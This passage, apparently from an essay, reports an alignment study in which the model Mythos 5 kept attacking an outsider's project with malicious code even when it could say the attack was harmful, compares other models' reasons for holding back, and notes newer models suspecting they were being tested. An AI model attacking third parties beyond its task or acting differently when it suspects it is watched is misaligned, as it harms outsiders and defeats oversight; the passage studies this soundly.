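Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue and, separately, asked it whether the attack would harm anyone. With about four additions, its answer was more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

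Adding the reason to stop therefore did not lower the rate of harmful action, just as an allergy does not change the rate of holds in the system with only the fault. This looks like a failure of reactivity, since the model could state the reason when asked. But the model may also have failed to take the reason into account while it was working, because it often attacked without mentioning possible harm in its reasoning.

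The result is compatible with weak reactivity because it concerns only one kind of reason, and the model seems to have reacted to another. When the summary included a section telling the model not to attack, as well as the 16 other additions, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Besides the model, the system that carried out the original test included the Institute's staff and the software that connected the model to the internet. A monitor that cut the connection when the model targeted an outsider could make the whole system react, even if the model never did. However, the replays count against the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, since the model usually obeyed an instruction but did not act on evidence of harm.

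In a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, the researchers also found that models could behave alike for different reasons. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 was therefore closer to being prevented from attacking than to refusing, and the researchers suggest that it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

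Even a model's written reasons may not show why it held back from an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also suspected much more often that they were being tested. The newer models may have refrained because an attack would hurt someone, or because they thought they were being watched. To find out, researchers would have to vary the harm and the suspicion separately.
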